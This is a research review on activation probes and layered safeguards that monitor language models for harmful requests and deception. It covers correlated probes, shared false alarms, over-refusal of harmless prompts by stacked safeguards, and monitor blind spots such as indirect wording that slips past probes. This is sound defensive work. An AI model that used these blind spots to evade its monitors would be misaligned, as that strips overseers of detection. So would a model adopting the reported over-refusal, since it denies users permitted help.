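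Experiments on another model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, show that a shared safe class doesn't always produce similar directions. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted one direction to separate harmful requests from neutral questions, and another to separate questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is, from the same neutral questions. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.25. They also trained a classifier to separate the harmful requests directly from the questions about the model, without any neutral examples, and it made no errors in cross-validation. The average score was +81.2 for the harmful requests, −78.4 for the questions about the model and +2.9 for the neutral questions.

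Khindkar and Povarova used only ten prompts per class, and each activation had 3,584 numbers, so many different directions would have separated their examples perfectly. They fitted the harmful-against-neutral direction in two standard ways on the same prompts, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.68. A cosine of 0.25 between different traits is therefore less striking than it would be if fits of the same trait agreed almost exactly.

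*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used more prompts and compared more categories on the same model. It computed each of eleven directions by subtracting the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. The harmless prompts for ten of the directions came from the same pool. The table gives the cosines between the directions for four harm categories from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse.

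| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 |

When Joad and colleagues drew fresh prompts from a single category, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so the lower values in the table aren't sampling noise. The six pairwise cosines in the table average 0.81, which means that one direction captures about 86% of the four vectors' energy. This is below the 95% level that Shah and colleagues used, so these four vectors alone would have an effective rank above 1.

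Directions for harms had much lower cosines with directions for other reasons to decline a request than with each other, even with the same harmless pool. A general safety direction and a direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. The overlap among harm directions is therefore partly specific to harms.

The choice of datasets probably adds to the similarity. Joad and colleagues had two general safety directions. One used harmful and harmless prompts from the same dataset, and its cosines with the four harms in the table were 0.51 to 0.73. The other used harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, as the directions for the four harms did, and its cosines with them were 0.81 to 0.89. The two safety sets may also differ in topic, but this gap is what one would expect if some of the similarity came from differences between datasets.

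An intervention on the model also suggests that the harms share a component. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma's activations and tested the model on prompts it had previously refused. Gemma then refused at most 6% of those in the four SORRY-Bench categories. In four categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete requests and requests for things the model can't do, it still refused 34% to 45%.

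### What is left without the main direction

The common direction might be the only place where a model represents these harms, or just the one that training finds most easily. Shah and colleagues tested this by removing each probe's own direction from the activations and training a new probe on the rest. If x is the original activation, the new probe reads

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w

which has no component along w. The new probes had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the originals. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, accuracy stayed at about 0.89.

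The replacement probes also largely point the same way. A single direction captured at least 84% of the energy in every layer of the Llama model (an effective rank of 1 at that threshold), but did not capture 95% in any layer. If the vectors were equally long and equally spaced, 84% would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84 between any two of them. All 55 harms therefore seem to differ from the Alpaca prompts along at least two directions.

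It is unclear how much this test shows. The data for each probe came from the individual tokens of 20 prompts. Unless the researchers kept whole prompts together when they split the data, the test tokens came from prompts the probe had already seen. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a similar experiment that removed the harm direction and refitted from scratch. It reaches the opposite conclusion, that the signal was concentrated and not spread over many directions. The two experiments also read different parts of the model, because Shah and colleagues' main probes read the output of the attention step within each layer, while the other paper concerns the residual stream.

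In another test, Shah and colleagues compared removing the directions of all 55 probes with removing only the main direction. Both raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 89% to 91%. The equal results fit the idea that one direction accounts for most of the effect, but a change of two responses is too small to be strong evidence.

The probes were much less accurate on new data. Shah and colleagues took the highest of the 55 scores for each of 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 0.65 for probes on the attention output and 0.60 for probes on the residual stream (guessing would give 0.5). The attention probes did better in the middle layers and missed more of the harmful prompts in the early and late layers. A direction that represented harmfulness in general should have worked on a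 new set of harmful prompts, so some of what the probes have in common is probably specific to the two datasets they were trained on.

Even two probes with a cosine similarity of 0.95 may raise false alarms on different harmless texts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that the harm direction is almost at right angles to the directions in which activations on harmless prompts vary most. On harmless text, activations may therefore vary much less along the large component that harm probes share than along the small components in which they differ.

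Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.95 have equal components along one direction and opposite components along another. If activations vary equally along both directions, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.95. If the variance along the second direction is ten times as large, the correlation falls to 0.59, and at 39 times it reaches zero. Shah and colleagues reported angles between their probes but not correlations between the scores, so their results don't show how often the probes would fire together on ordinary traffic.

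### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between probe scores in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They trained 16 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, each for a different kind of deception, and seven control probes for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking, role-play and admitting ignorance.

The researchers trained all the probes on the same 200 or so short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They fed each statement to the model as if the model had written it, once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. For the evasion probe, one instruction was to answer directly and the other was to deflect or change the subject. Each probe therefore had its own negative examples, unlike the 55 harm probes. The probes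 didn't see the last five tokens of each statement, so they couldn't rely on whether it turned out to be true.

In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer accounted for 2.7% and the set of factual statements for 2.5%.

Natarajan and colleagues then ran the 23 probes on the model's responses in ten deception datasets, correlated the scores of every pair, and sorted the probes into groups.

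| Probes in the group | Correlations within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit | (alone) |
| The seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

The names of the probes again don't reliably indicate their overlap. The instruction for the forgery probe was to fabricate details or evidence that make an answer more credible, and the instruction for the counterfeit probe was to make up sources or evidence. Although these instructions are nearly the same, the counterfeit probe is not in any group. The forgery probe has a correlation of at least 0.84 with the evasion probe, whose instruction ruled out lying.

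Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 probes pick up a smaller number of underlying directions for the intent to deceive. This conclusion calls for some caution because the control probes correlate with each other about as strongly as the probes in the two looser deception groups do, even though the control subjects (jokes, privacy and ignorance) have little in common. The shared statements and similarly formatted instructions could explain part of the correlation.

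Combining ten datasets may also have raised the correlations. If two probes both score role-play higher than plain factual answers, their scores will be correlated across the combined data even if they are unrelated within each dataset. Correct detections explain less of the correlation, because two probes with an AUC of 0.7 and unrelated errors would have a correlation of only about 0.12 on a test set that was half deceptive.

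Suppose, however, that the same correlations hold on honest responses, that the scores are normally distributed, and that each probe flags 1% of honest responses. If two probes have a correlation of 0.84, each would also flag 43% of the honest responses that the other flags. With a correlation of 0.97, each would flag 74% of them. Even in the most strongly correlated group, each extra probe would therefore add some false alarms of its own.

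### Matching the probe to the deception

Probes can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. A generic probe, trained using prompts that told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 deception probes separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

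The last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how all of them had done on the dataset. The smallest dataset has 54 responses, so an AUC of about 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. With that much error, one of 16 equally good probes would probably look better than the rest by luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, and was among the top three in 67%. The advantage is therefore partly real, but finding the right probe requires labelled examples of the deception in question.

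The researchers also tested whether they could choose a probe in advance based on the type of deception. They had a language model generate a new dataset for each of the 16 types, worded differently from the training instructions. The probe for the matching type beat the generic probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It was among the top three deception probes on eight, compared with three expected by chance. On several datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many probes did well, which suggests that part of what they detect is common to different kinds of deception.

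### Why running all sixteen doesn't give 0.797

Reaching an average AUC of 0.797 requires somebody to pick the right probe for each dataset, but the operators of a deployed system don't know in advance which kind of deception to expect. If they run all 16 probes under an OR rule, they keep the most suitable probe's detections but also get the false alarms from the other 15.

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The generic probe wrongly flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly treats it as honest. A system that flags an answer when either probe does would therefore flag this one.

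The loss can be large. Suppose one probe has an AUC of 0.797 for a given kind of deception, the other 15 carry no information about it, and all the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 16 scores then has an AUC of only about 0.59. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the informative probe alone would catch 12.5% of deceptive responses. If all 16 probes share that 1% equally, the whole set catches 2.9%, and almost a third of those catches are chance alarms from the uninformative probes.

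Real probes should do better than this, since their errors are correlated and several of them respond to the same deception. But if all 16 scores rose and fell together, the OR rule would behave like a single probe and would not reach 0.797, because the best single probe reached 0.721. The set could match or beat the best probe for each dataset only if several probes detected the same deception while making different mistakes on honest text.

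Adding a probe can also make a combination worse. On one dataset, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to score honest responses above deceptive ones. In an OR rule, such a probe raises most of its alarms on honest text. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but leave testing this to future work.

### Personality traits

Directions for personality traits seem to overlap less than directions for harms. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed ten vectors in *PERSONA*, one for each end of the five personality dimensions known as the Big Five. Each vector is the average activation when the model follows instructions to show a trait minus the average when it follows instructions to suppress it. The traits therefore share no negative class that could make their vectors more similar.

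Feng and colleagues describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, with some exceptions. Opposite ends of a dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", have strongly negative cosines. A probe for one would tend to score low when a probe for the other scored high, so the two would rarely fire together. "Nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine, though they belong to different dimensions. The researchers think this is because anxiety and inattention often appear together in the model's training text.

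They also tested whether changing one trait affected another. They added a fixed amount of the "outgoing" vector to the activations and varied the amount of the "compassionate" vector. On a 100-point scale, the model's agreeableness changed by between −5.7 and +7.4 points, while its extraversion never changed by more than 1.2. One would expect a small side effect from vectors that are nearly at right angles. But the scores are another language model's ratings of the responses, so they measure the tested model's behavior rather than what a probe would have scored.

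Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In small Llama and Qwen models, they measured the cosine similarity between a sycophancy vector and vectors for the six traits of the HEXACO personality scale. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector and had little or no similarity to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. If probes built from these vectors behaved as the similarities suggest, a sycophancy probe could raise false alarms on replies that are merely lively and sociable.

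The sycophancy vector also overlapped with the one for honesty-humility. This is surprising because, on the HEXACO scale, people with low honesty-humility flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, a part of the trait, may make a model more willing to defer to the user. Their results are preliminary, and they expect that prompts with more varied language and style would make the trait vectors overlap less.

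## Tests on harmless text: shared false alarms and assembled detectors

Correlations between probes' scores give only a rough idea of how many false alarms a set of detectors will raise. A more direct test is to run the whole set on harmless text and count the requests that go unanswered. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Only two of the seven are activation probes, so the results mostly concern systems that combine probes with other safeguards.

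### Seven safeguards around one model

Both probes are linear. One reads an early layer and the other a middle layer. Two filters check only the prompt, one for passages to which the model assigns low probability and the other for unusual tokens. A guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, classifies both the prompt and the reply. The last two safeguards change how Vicuna answers. One is a system prompt that encourages refusals. The other makes four copies of the user's prompt, scrambles 10% of the characters in each, and refuses or answers depending on what Vicuna does with most of the copies.

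Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the probes and filters so that each would block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions. They then tested all seven safeguards on harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, whose 100 harmless prompts are counterparts to its harmful ones, and from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They counted a prompt as refused if a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna itself declined to answer.

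| | JailbreakBench, 100 harmless prompts | OR-Bench, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Scrambled copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| System prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard, each run alone | 60% | 90% |
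| The same, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

The rates for single safeguards include Vicuna's own refusals. On JailbreakBench, Vicuna alone refused 8 of the 100 prompts, and the early-layer probe blocked 7. These add up to the 15 refusals in the table, so the probe blocked none of the prompts that Vicuna would have refused anyway. The middle-layer probe blocked 26 prompts, which is also its total in the table, so these must include all 8 that Vicuna refused. Only the other 18 false alarms denied users an answer they would otherwise have received.

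### A 1% threshold on different harmless text

The probes' thresholds worked roughly as intended on the calibration instructions, where the middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% and the early-layer probe 1.3%. On OR-Bench, the middle-layer probe blocked 15% and the early-layer probe 1%.

A developer who allowed each probe a 1% false-alarm rate would expect the pair to flag at most 2% of harmless requests. On JailbreakBench, the two together flagged at least 26%, and as many as 33% if their false alarms didn't overlap. The Bonferroni limit on a combined rate therefore holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. These figures don't predict the rate on everyday traffic, because the prompts in both benchmarks are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

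Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how well each probe's score separated one harmless collection from another. The early-layer probe separated them with an AUC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.643, so it largely detects the kind of text. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, with an AUC of 0.933, but it also separated the harmless collections with an AUC of 0.792. If several probes respond to the kind of text in the same way, a change in the traffic could raise all their false-alarm rates at once.

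### How much of the overlap comes from the detectors

If the seven safeguards' refusals on JailbreakBench were independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81% of the prompts. The actual figure was 60%, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards reject many of the same harmless prompts. They got the 81% by multiplying the shares that each safeguard lets through:

1 − 0.61 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.81

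This calculation counts Vicuna's own refusals seven times. For example, the two filters blocked none of these prompts, but each contributes a factor of 0.92 because Vicuna refused eight of them by itself. Much of the apparent overlap comes from counting the same eight refusals in every safeguard's total.

To count them once, suppose that each safeguard's refusals include those eight, and consider the 92 prompts that Vicuna answers on its own. The system prompt lets through 61 of the 92, the guard model and the middle-layer probe 74 each, the scrambled copies 80 and the early-layer probe 85. Independence would then give

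1 − 0.92 × (61/92) × (74/92)² × (80/92) × (85/92) ≈ 0.68

The assumption must hold for safeguards that only block, because Vicuna still refuses whatever it would have refused without them. It is less certain for the other two, because Vicuna might answer a scrambled copy of a prompt when it would have refused the original.

This correction shrinks the gap between the independence estimate and the actual figure from 21 percentage points to 8. The remaining gap is larger than expected by chance. If the additional refusals fell at random on the 92 prompts, about 32 prompts would get past all seven safeguards, with a standard deviation of just under 3, but 40 did. On OR-Bench, the same correction lowers the independence estimate from 97% to about 92%, close to the actual 90%. The system prompt alone led to refusals on 86% of prompts there, so the other safeguards could add few more.

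### Why the assembled system refused more

With all seven safeguards running together, Vicuna refused 83 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts. These were the 60 prompts it had refused with at least one of the safeguards running alone, and 23 it had answered with each safeguard running alone. On OR-Bench, Vicuna with all seven safeguards refused 398 of 400 prompts.

A set of probes that only read activations can't produce such extra refusals, because it flags a request exactly when at least one probe would flag it alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how Vicuna answers. In the assembled system, Vicuna receives the scrambled copies with the system prompt that encourages refusals. It may answer a slightly garbled request under its normal instructions and a clear request under the stricter ones, but refuse a garbled request under the stricter ones.

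The results without the guard model fit this explanation. Removing it lowered the share of harmless prompts refused with at least one safeguard from 60% to 56%, but the assembled system still refused 82%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that the other safeguards had altered. This is harder to reconcile with their description, in which the probes score the raw prompt before either of those safeguards acts. Both assembled systems tested on harmless prompts included the system prompt and the scrambled copies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of combining detectors that only block.

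The test a developer needs depends on what the system does after an alarm. If an alarm only blocks the request or sends it to a reviewer, the developer can run the probes separately on the same harmless text and calculate the combined false-alarm rate from the results. If an alarm leads the system to steer the model or rewrite its instructions, the developer has to test the assembled system.

The experiment was uninformative on a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat. Without any safeguards, the model refused 50% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 88% of those from OR-Bench. With all seven safeguards, it refused every prompt in both sets, so the results can't show whether the safeguards' false alarms overlap more or less than independent ones would.

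### Sensitive words in innocent contexts

Vocabulary is one reason different detectors raise false alarms on the same text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Many such probes pool their token scores in ways that favour the highest ones, so a single word such as "Ebola" can determine the result even if the surrounding text is harmless. Earlier probes still raised these false alarms after training on a substantial amount of harmless scientific text.

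To test this, He and colleagues took 64 words associated with biological weapons and 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, memes, typo corrections and questions about word origins. A language model wrote a request for each combination of word and context, and a second model rated how suspicious the requests were. The researchers kept the 448 requests it rated clearly innocent.

Every type of probe had a lower AUC with these requests as the harmless examples than on the usual biology tests. The AUC of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier fell by a comparable amount. Such a classifier may therefore confirm some of the probes' false alarms when it is the second detector in a cascade.

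He et al. tried to make probes depend less on single words. Their method averages the token scores over every stretch of 16 consecutive tokens and trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest averages. On harmless training examples, it also penalises scores that vary widely along the text. On the standard biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new probe scored 82% on a measure of performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, compared with 65% for an earlier probe that gave the highest-scoring stretches most of the weight. The improvement on the innocent requests was much smaller, with AUC rising by 1.5 percentage points on the Llama model and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B.

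Part of the difficulty may be that the eight stretches overlap too much to count as separate evidence. Neighbouring stretches share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can raise all eight averages. The penalty on varying scores discourages such spikes during training, but the pooling rule alone does not prevent them.

Two of the paper's examples show what the method can and can't fix. In one, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. The earlier probe flagged this request, but the new one did not. In the other, a player asks for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, and most of the probes raised a false alarm. These probes had different pooling rules but were all meant to detect the same harm, so varying a probe's design doesn't guarantee different mistakes. He and colleagues report that long expert conversations full of technical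 terms also remain difficult.

### Legitimate work on dangerous subjects

A security analyst may need to examine the same malware that a criminal wants to deploy. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether probes can tell legitimate requests from harmful ones in such cases. Its main test uses 70 pairs of requests with the same subject and similar phrasing. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as research, moderation or authorised defence.

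Schwarz built one probe for each of five models, using the difference between the model's average activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Shah and colleagues also used Alpaca for the safe examples in their 55 harm probes. Schwarz set each threshold so that the probe flagged 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests each probe flagged, including its false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

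| Model | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Matched harmless requests flagged, of 70 | XSTest prompts flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The false-positive rate was 69% to 99% on the matched requests but at most 1.2% on XSTest. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that the probes could distinguish dangerous requests from similar-looking harmless ones. On three further sets, totaling 380 pairs, the rate on matched harmless requests ranged from 47% to 100%.

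The scores do contain some information about what the user is asking for. In 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But the scores also vary so much by subject that a harmless request about one subject often scores higher than a harmful request about another. No single threshold therefore separates harmful requests from harmless ones well. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%.

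Each probe in this experiment ran on a different model, so the results don't measure how often two probes on the same model flag the same harmless request. But at such high false-positive rates, a large overlap is unavoidable. If two probes on the same model each flagged 57 of the 70 harmless requests, both would flag at least 44 of them. Blocking only requests that both probes flag would still stop more than 60% of the harmless requests.

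More flexible classifiers trained on the same activations instead missed many of the harmful requests. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, again with thresholds set on the original harmful requests. They flagged only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, though they also flagged only 0% to 21% of the matched harmless ones.

The training data seem to be a large part of the problem. Simple classifiers that used only word or character-sequence frequencies, with no activations, failed in a similar way. Their AUC fell from about 0.98 on the original kind of data to between 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs. Word counts are enough to distinguish harmful requests from everyday instructions, so training on that contrast does little to make a probe learn anything subtler.

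Training on matched pairs worked much better. On three of the models, classifiers trained this way reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two separately collected sets. These figures may be somewhat inflated. A classifier based on word counts also reached 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so the harmful and harmless versions must still differ in wording. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz alone reviewed and labelled them. In a check by another language model, 93% of the pairs matched in topic but only 72% were similar in form.

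Probes trained on a wider range of examples, with none of the matched pairs, also did better. Schwarz fitted two other kinds of probe to about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Both account for how activations vary within the data, as well as the difference between the averages. On the 70 pairs, the probes flagged 87% to 97% of harmful requests and 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other sets, they flagged only 5% to 14% of harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. Because the method, the data and the way of reading the activations all changed at once, we can't tell from this experiment how much the extra categories contributed.

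### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

The clearest evidence that two probes on the same model share false alarms comes from tests of deception probes. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on new responses in which nobody was trying to deceive the user. One probe was trained on factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

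The responses included sarcasm, answers from a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, and lines rehearsed by an actor, such as a student's invented excuse for late homework. On these and on counterfactual statements, both probes had false-positive rates of 87% to 100%. If each probe flags at least 87% of the same responses, at least 74% must trigger both, so a second deception probe would protect little against false alarms on this kind of text.

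False content alone doesn't explain the alarms. Both probes' false-positive rates stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a creative-writing scenario. When the model recites an actor's lines, it also repeats a lie someone else wrote, but its instructions tell it to play a part. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes react to role-play, incorrect facts or topics related to deception, and don't distinguish a lie from a harmless line. Both rates were also below 36% when the model spoke as an alien new to Earth. This is weaker evidence because the alien's answers could be true, as in the paper's example, where it correctly says that Russia is the largest country.

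When the model played a medieval peasant who believed false things, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the responses and the other probe flagged 4%. An OR rule would flag at least 96% of them, and an AND rule at most 4%. The same two probes can share nearly all their false alarms on one kind of harmless text and almost none on another, so a single correlation measured on mixed text could be misleading.

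Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models. Both of their probes are meant to detect the same trait. A deception probe and a hate-speech probe may share fewer false alarms, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Shared errors between models

If probes make the same mistakes because they read the same activations, running them on different models might help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied linear probes that classify claims as true or false. They paired up 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested the pairs on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations. They counted how often both members of a pair classified the same false claim as true.

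For comparison, the researchers asked each model directly whether the claim was true. The models classified claims as true much more readily than the probes did, which alone would have produced more shared errors. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold for each model's answers until the model and its probe classified the same share of claims as true.

| Type of probe | Both probes accept a false claim | Both models' answers accept it |
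|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Logistic regression | 8.8% | 14.5% |

The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. If errors had been independent, the shared-error rate would have been 5.4% for the first type of probe and 9.3% for the models' answers. Correlation raised these rates by 3.7 and 4.0 percentage points, respectively. Errors were slightly more correlated for these probes than for the answers (0.28 against 0.25), although a difference this small could be due to chance. For logistic regression probes, errors were clearly more correlated than for the answers.

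For the first type of probe, pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic regression probes, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also checked whether the probes made the same errors because they had learned from the same examples. They split the training data in two and trained the two probes in each pair on different halves. This reduced the error correlation by 0.043 for logistic regression and did not reduce it for the other type. The rate of shared errors didn't change for either. Shared training examples therefore explain little of the overlap here. But both halves came from the same datasets, so the probes could still have learned the same shortcuts.

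These results bear only indirectly on a set of probes for different harms in one model. Gorbett and colleagues' probes all detect the same trait, which probably makes their errors more alike than those of a weapons probe and a fraud probe. But each reads a different model's activations, which may make their errors less alike than those of probes that all read the same activations. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

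The error rates are also much higher than a deployed monitor's. The truth probes wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that rate much of the overlap between their errors occurs by chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an alarm correlation of 0.28 would account for nearly all of the overlap, though the correlation may be weaker at such a strict threshold.

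## Tests on harms that the probes were not built for

### A table of harms and probes

A set of probes can have an acceptable combined false-alarm rate and still miss whole categories of harm. To find these gaps, a developer can make a table with a row for each harm and a column for each probe. Each cell gives the share of that harm's cases that the probe flags at its deployed threshold. The invented example below has three probes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%.

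| Harm | Weapons probe | Fraud probe | Harassment probe | At least one probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice | 75% | 1% | 3% | 76% |
| Fraud, plainly worded | 1% | 75% | 3% | 76% |
| Fraud, indirectly worded | 1% | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Bomb threat to extort money | 20% | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Animal cruelty | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The last column is calculated as if the probes' misses were independent. A cell of 1% means that the probe is not detecting the harm, because each probe also flags 1% of harmless text. Together the three probes flag 3% of harmless text, so they detect animal cruelty no better than chance.

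The cells need detection rates at a fixed threshold, which are easy to get wrong. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

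The table shows three kinds of gap. No probe was built to detect animal cruelty. The fraud probe misses most fraud when the wording is unfamiliar. The bomb threat raises all three scores, but usually not enough to trigger any of the probes.

### Harms spread over several probes

Suppose a bomb threat scores 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless average on each of the three probes. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33, so no probe fires. But the three scores add up to 4.5. If the scores are independent on harmless text, their sum has a standard deviation of √3, and the standardised sum is

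4.5 / √3 ≈ 2.6

which is above the threshold.

Individual bomb threats will score higher or lower than this. If each probe's score is normally distributed around 1.5, a threshold on the standardised sum catches 61% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and an OR rule with the same combined rate catches 30%. For a harm that raises only one probe's score, by 3 standard deviations, the OR rule catches 62% and the sum catches 28%. A developer unsure which kind of harm to expect can run both rules, each at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Together they catch at least 51% of the bomb threats and at least 53% of the harm that raises only one score.

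This advantage depends heavily on the scores being independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ on harmless text, the standard deviation of the sum is √(3 + 6ρ). Once ρ exceeds about 0.12, the standardised sum in the example falls below 2.33. The correlations were much higher within most groups of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 deception probes.

### Familiar harms in unfamiliar forms

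Probes usually do worse on a new dataset, even when it contains the harm they were trained to detect. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measures this with 29 datasets, training probes on 28 and testing them on the one left out. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on unseen examples from the training datasets.

Activations often contain information that a probe doesn't use. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), probes for three different concepts reached an AUC of 0.98 when their training data came from the same source as the test data, so the lower scores of probes trained on synthetic data reflect gaps in that data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harm probes failed on unfamiliar data, even though the same language models classified harmful and harmless texts accurately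 when asked directly.

Adding training data doesn't always close the gap. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested probes on requests that mix languages and found scores near chance. Retraining the harm probe on ten languages lowered the average AUC by 0.006.

Wording also matters within a single language. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. The model under test, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, two graders still both rated at least one answer harmful.

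Karne then ran seven monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Three read the model's activations. The linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the request, the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and Latent Guard compares the activation with averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The other four are separate language models that read the text. The table shows how many of the indirect requests each monitor flagged.

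| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The two probes had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on these requests, but they missed nearly four-fifths of the ones that the model answered. A coverage table with a single row for "harmful requests" would not show this, because the requests that the model refuses anyway raise the average.

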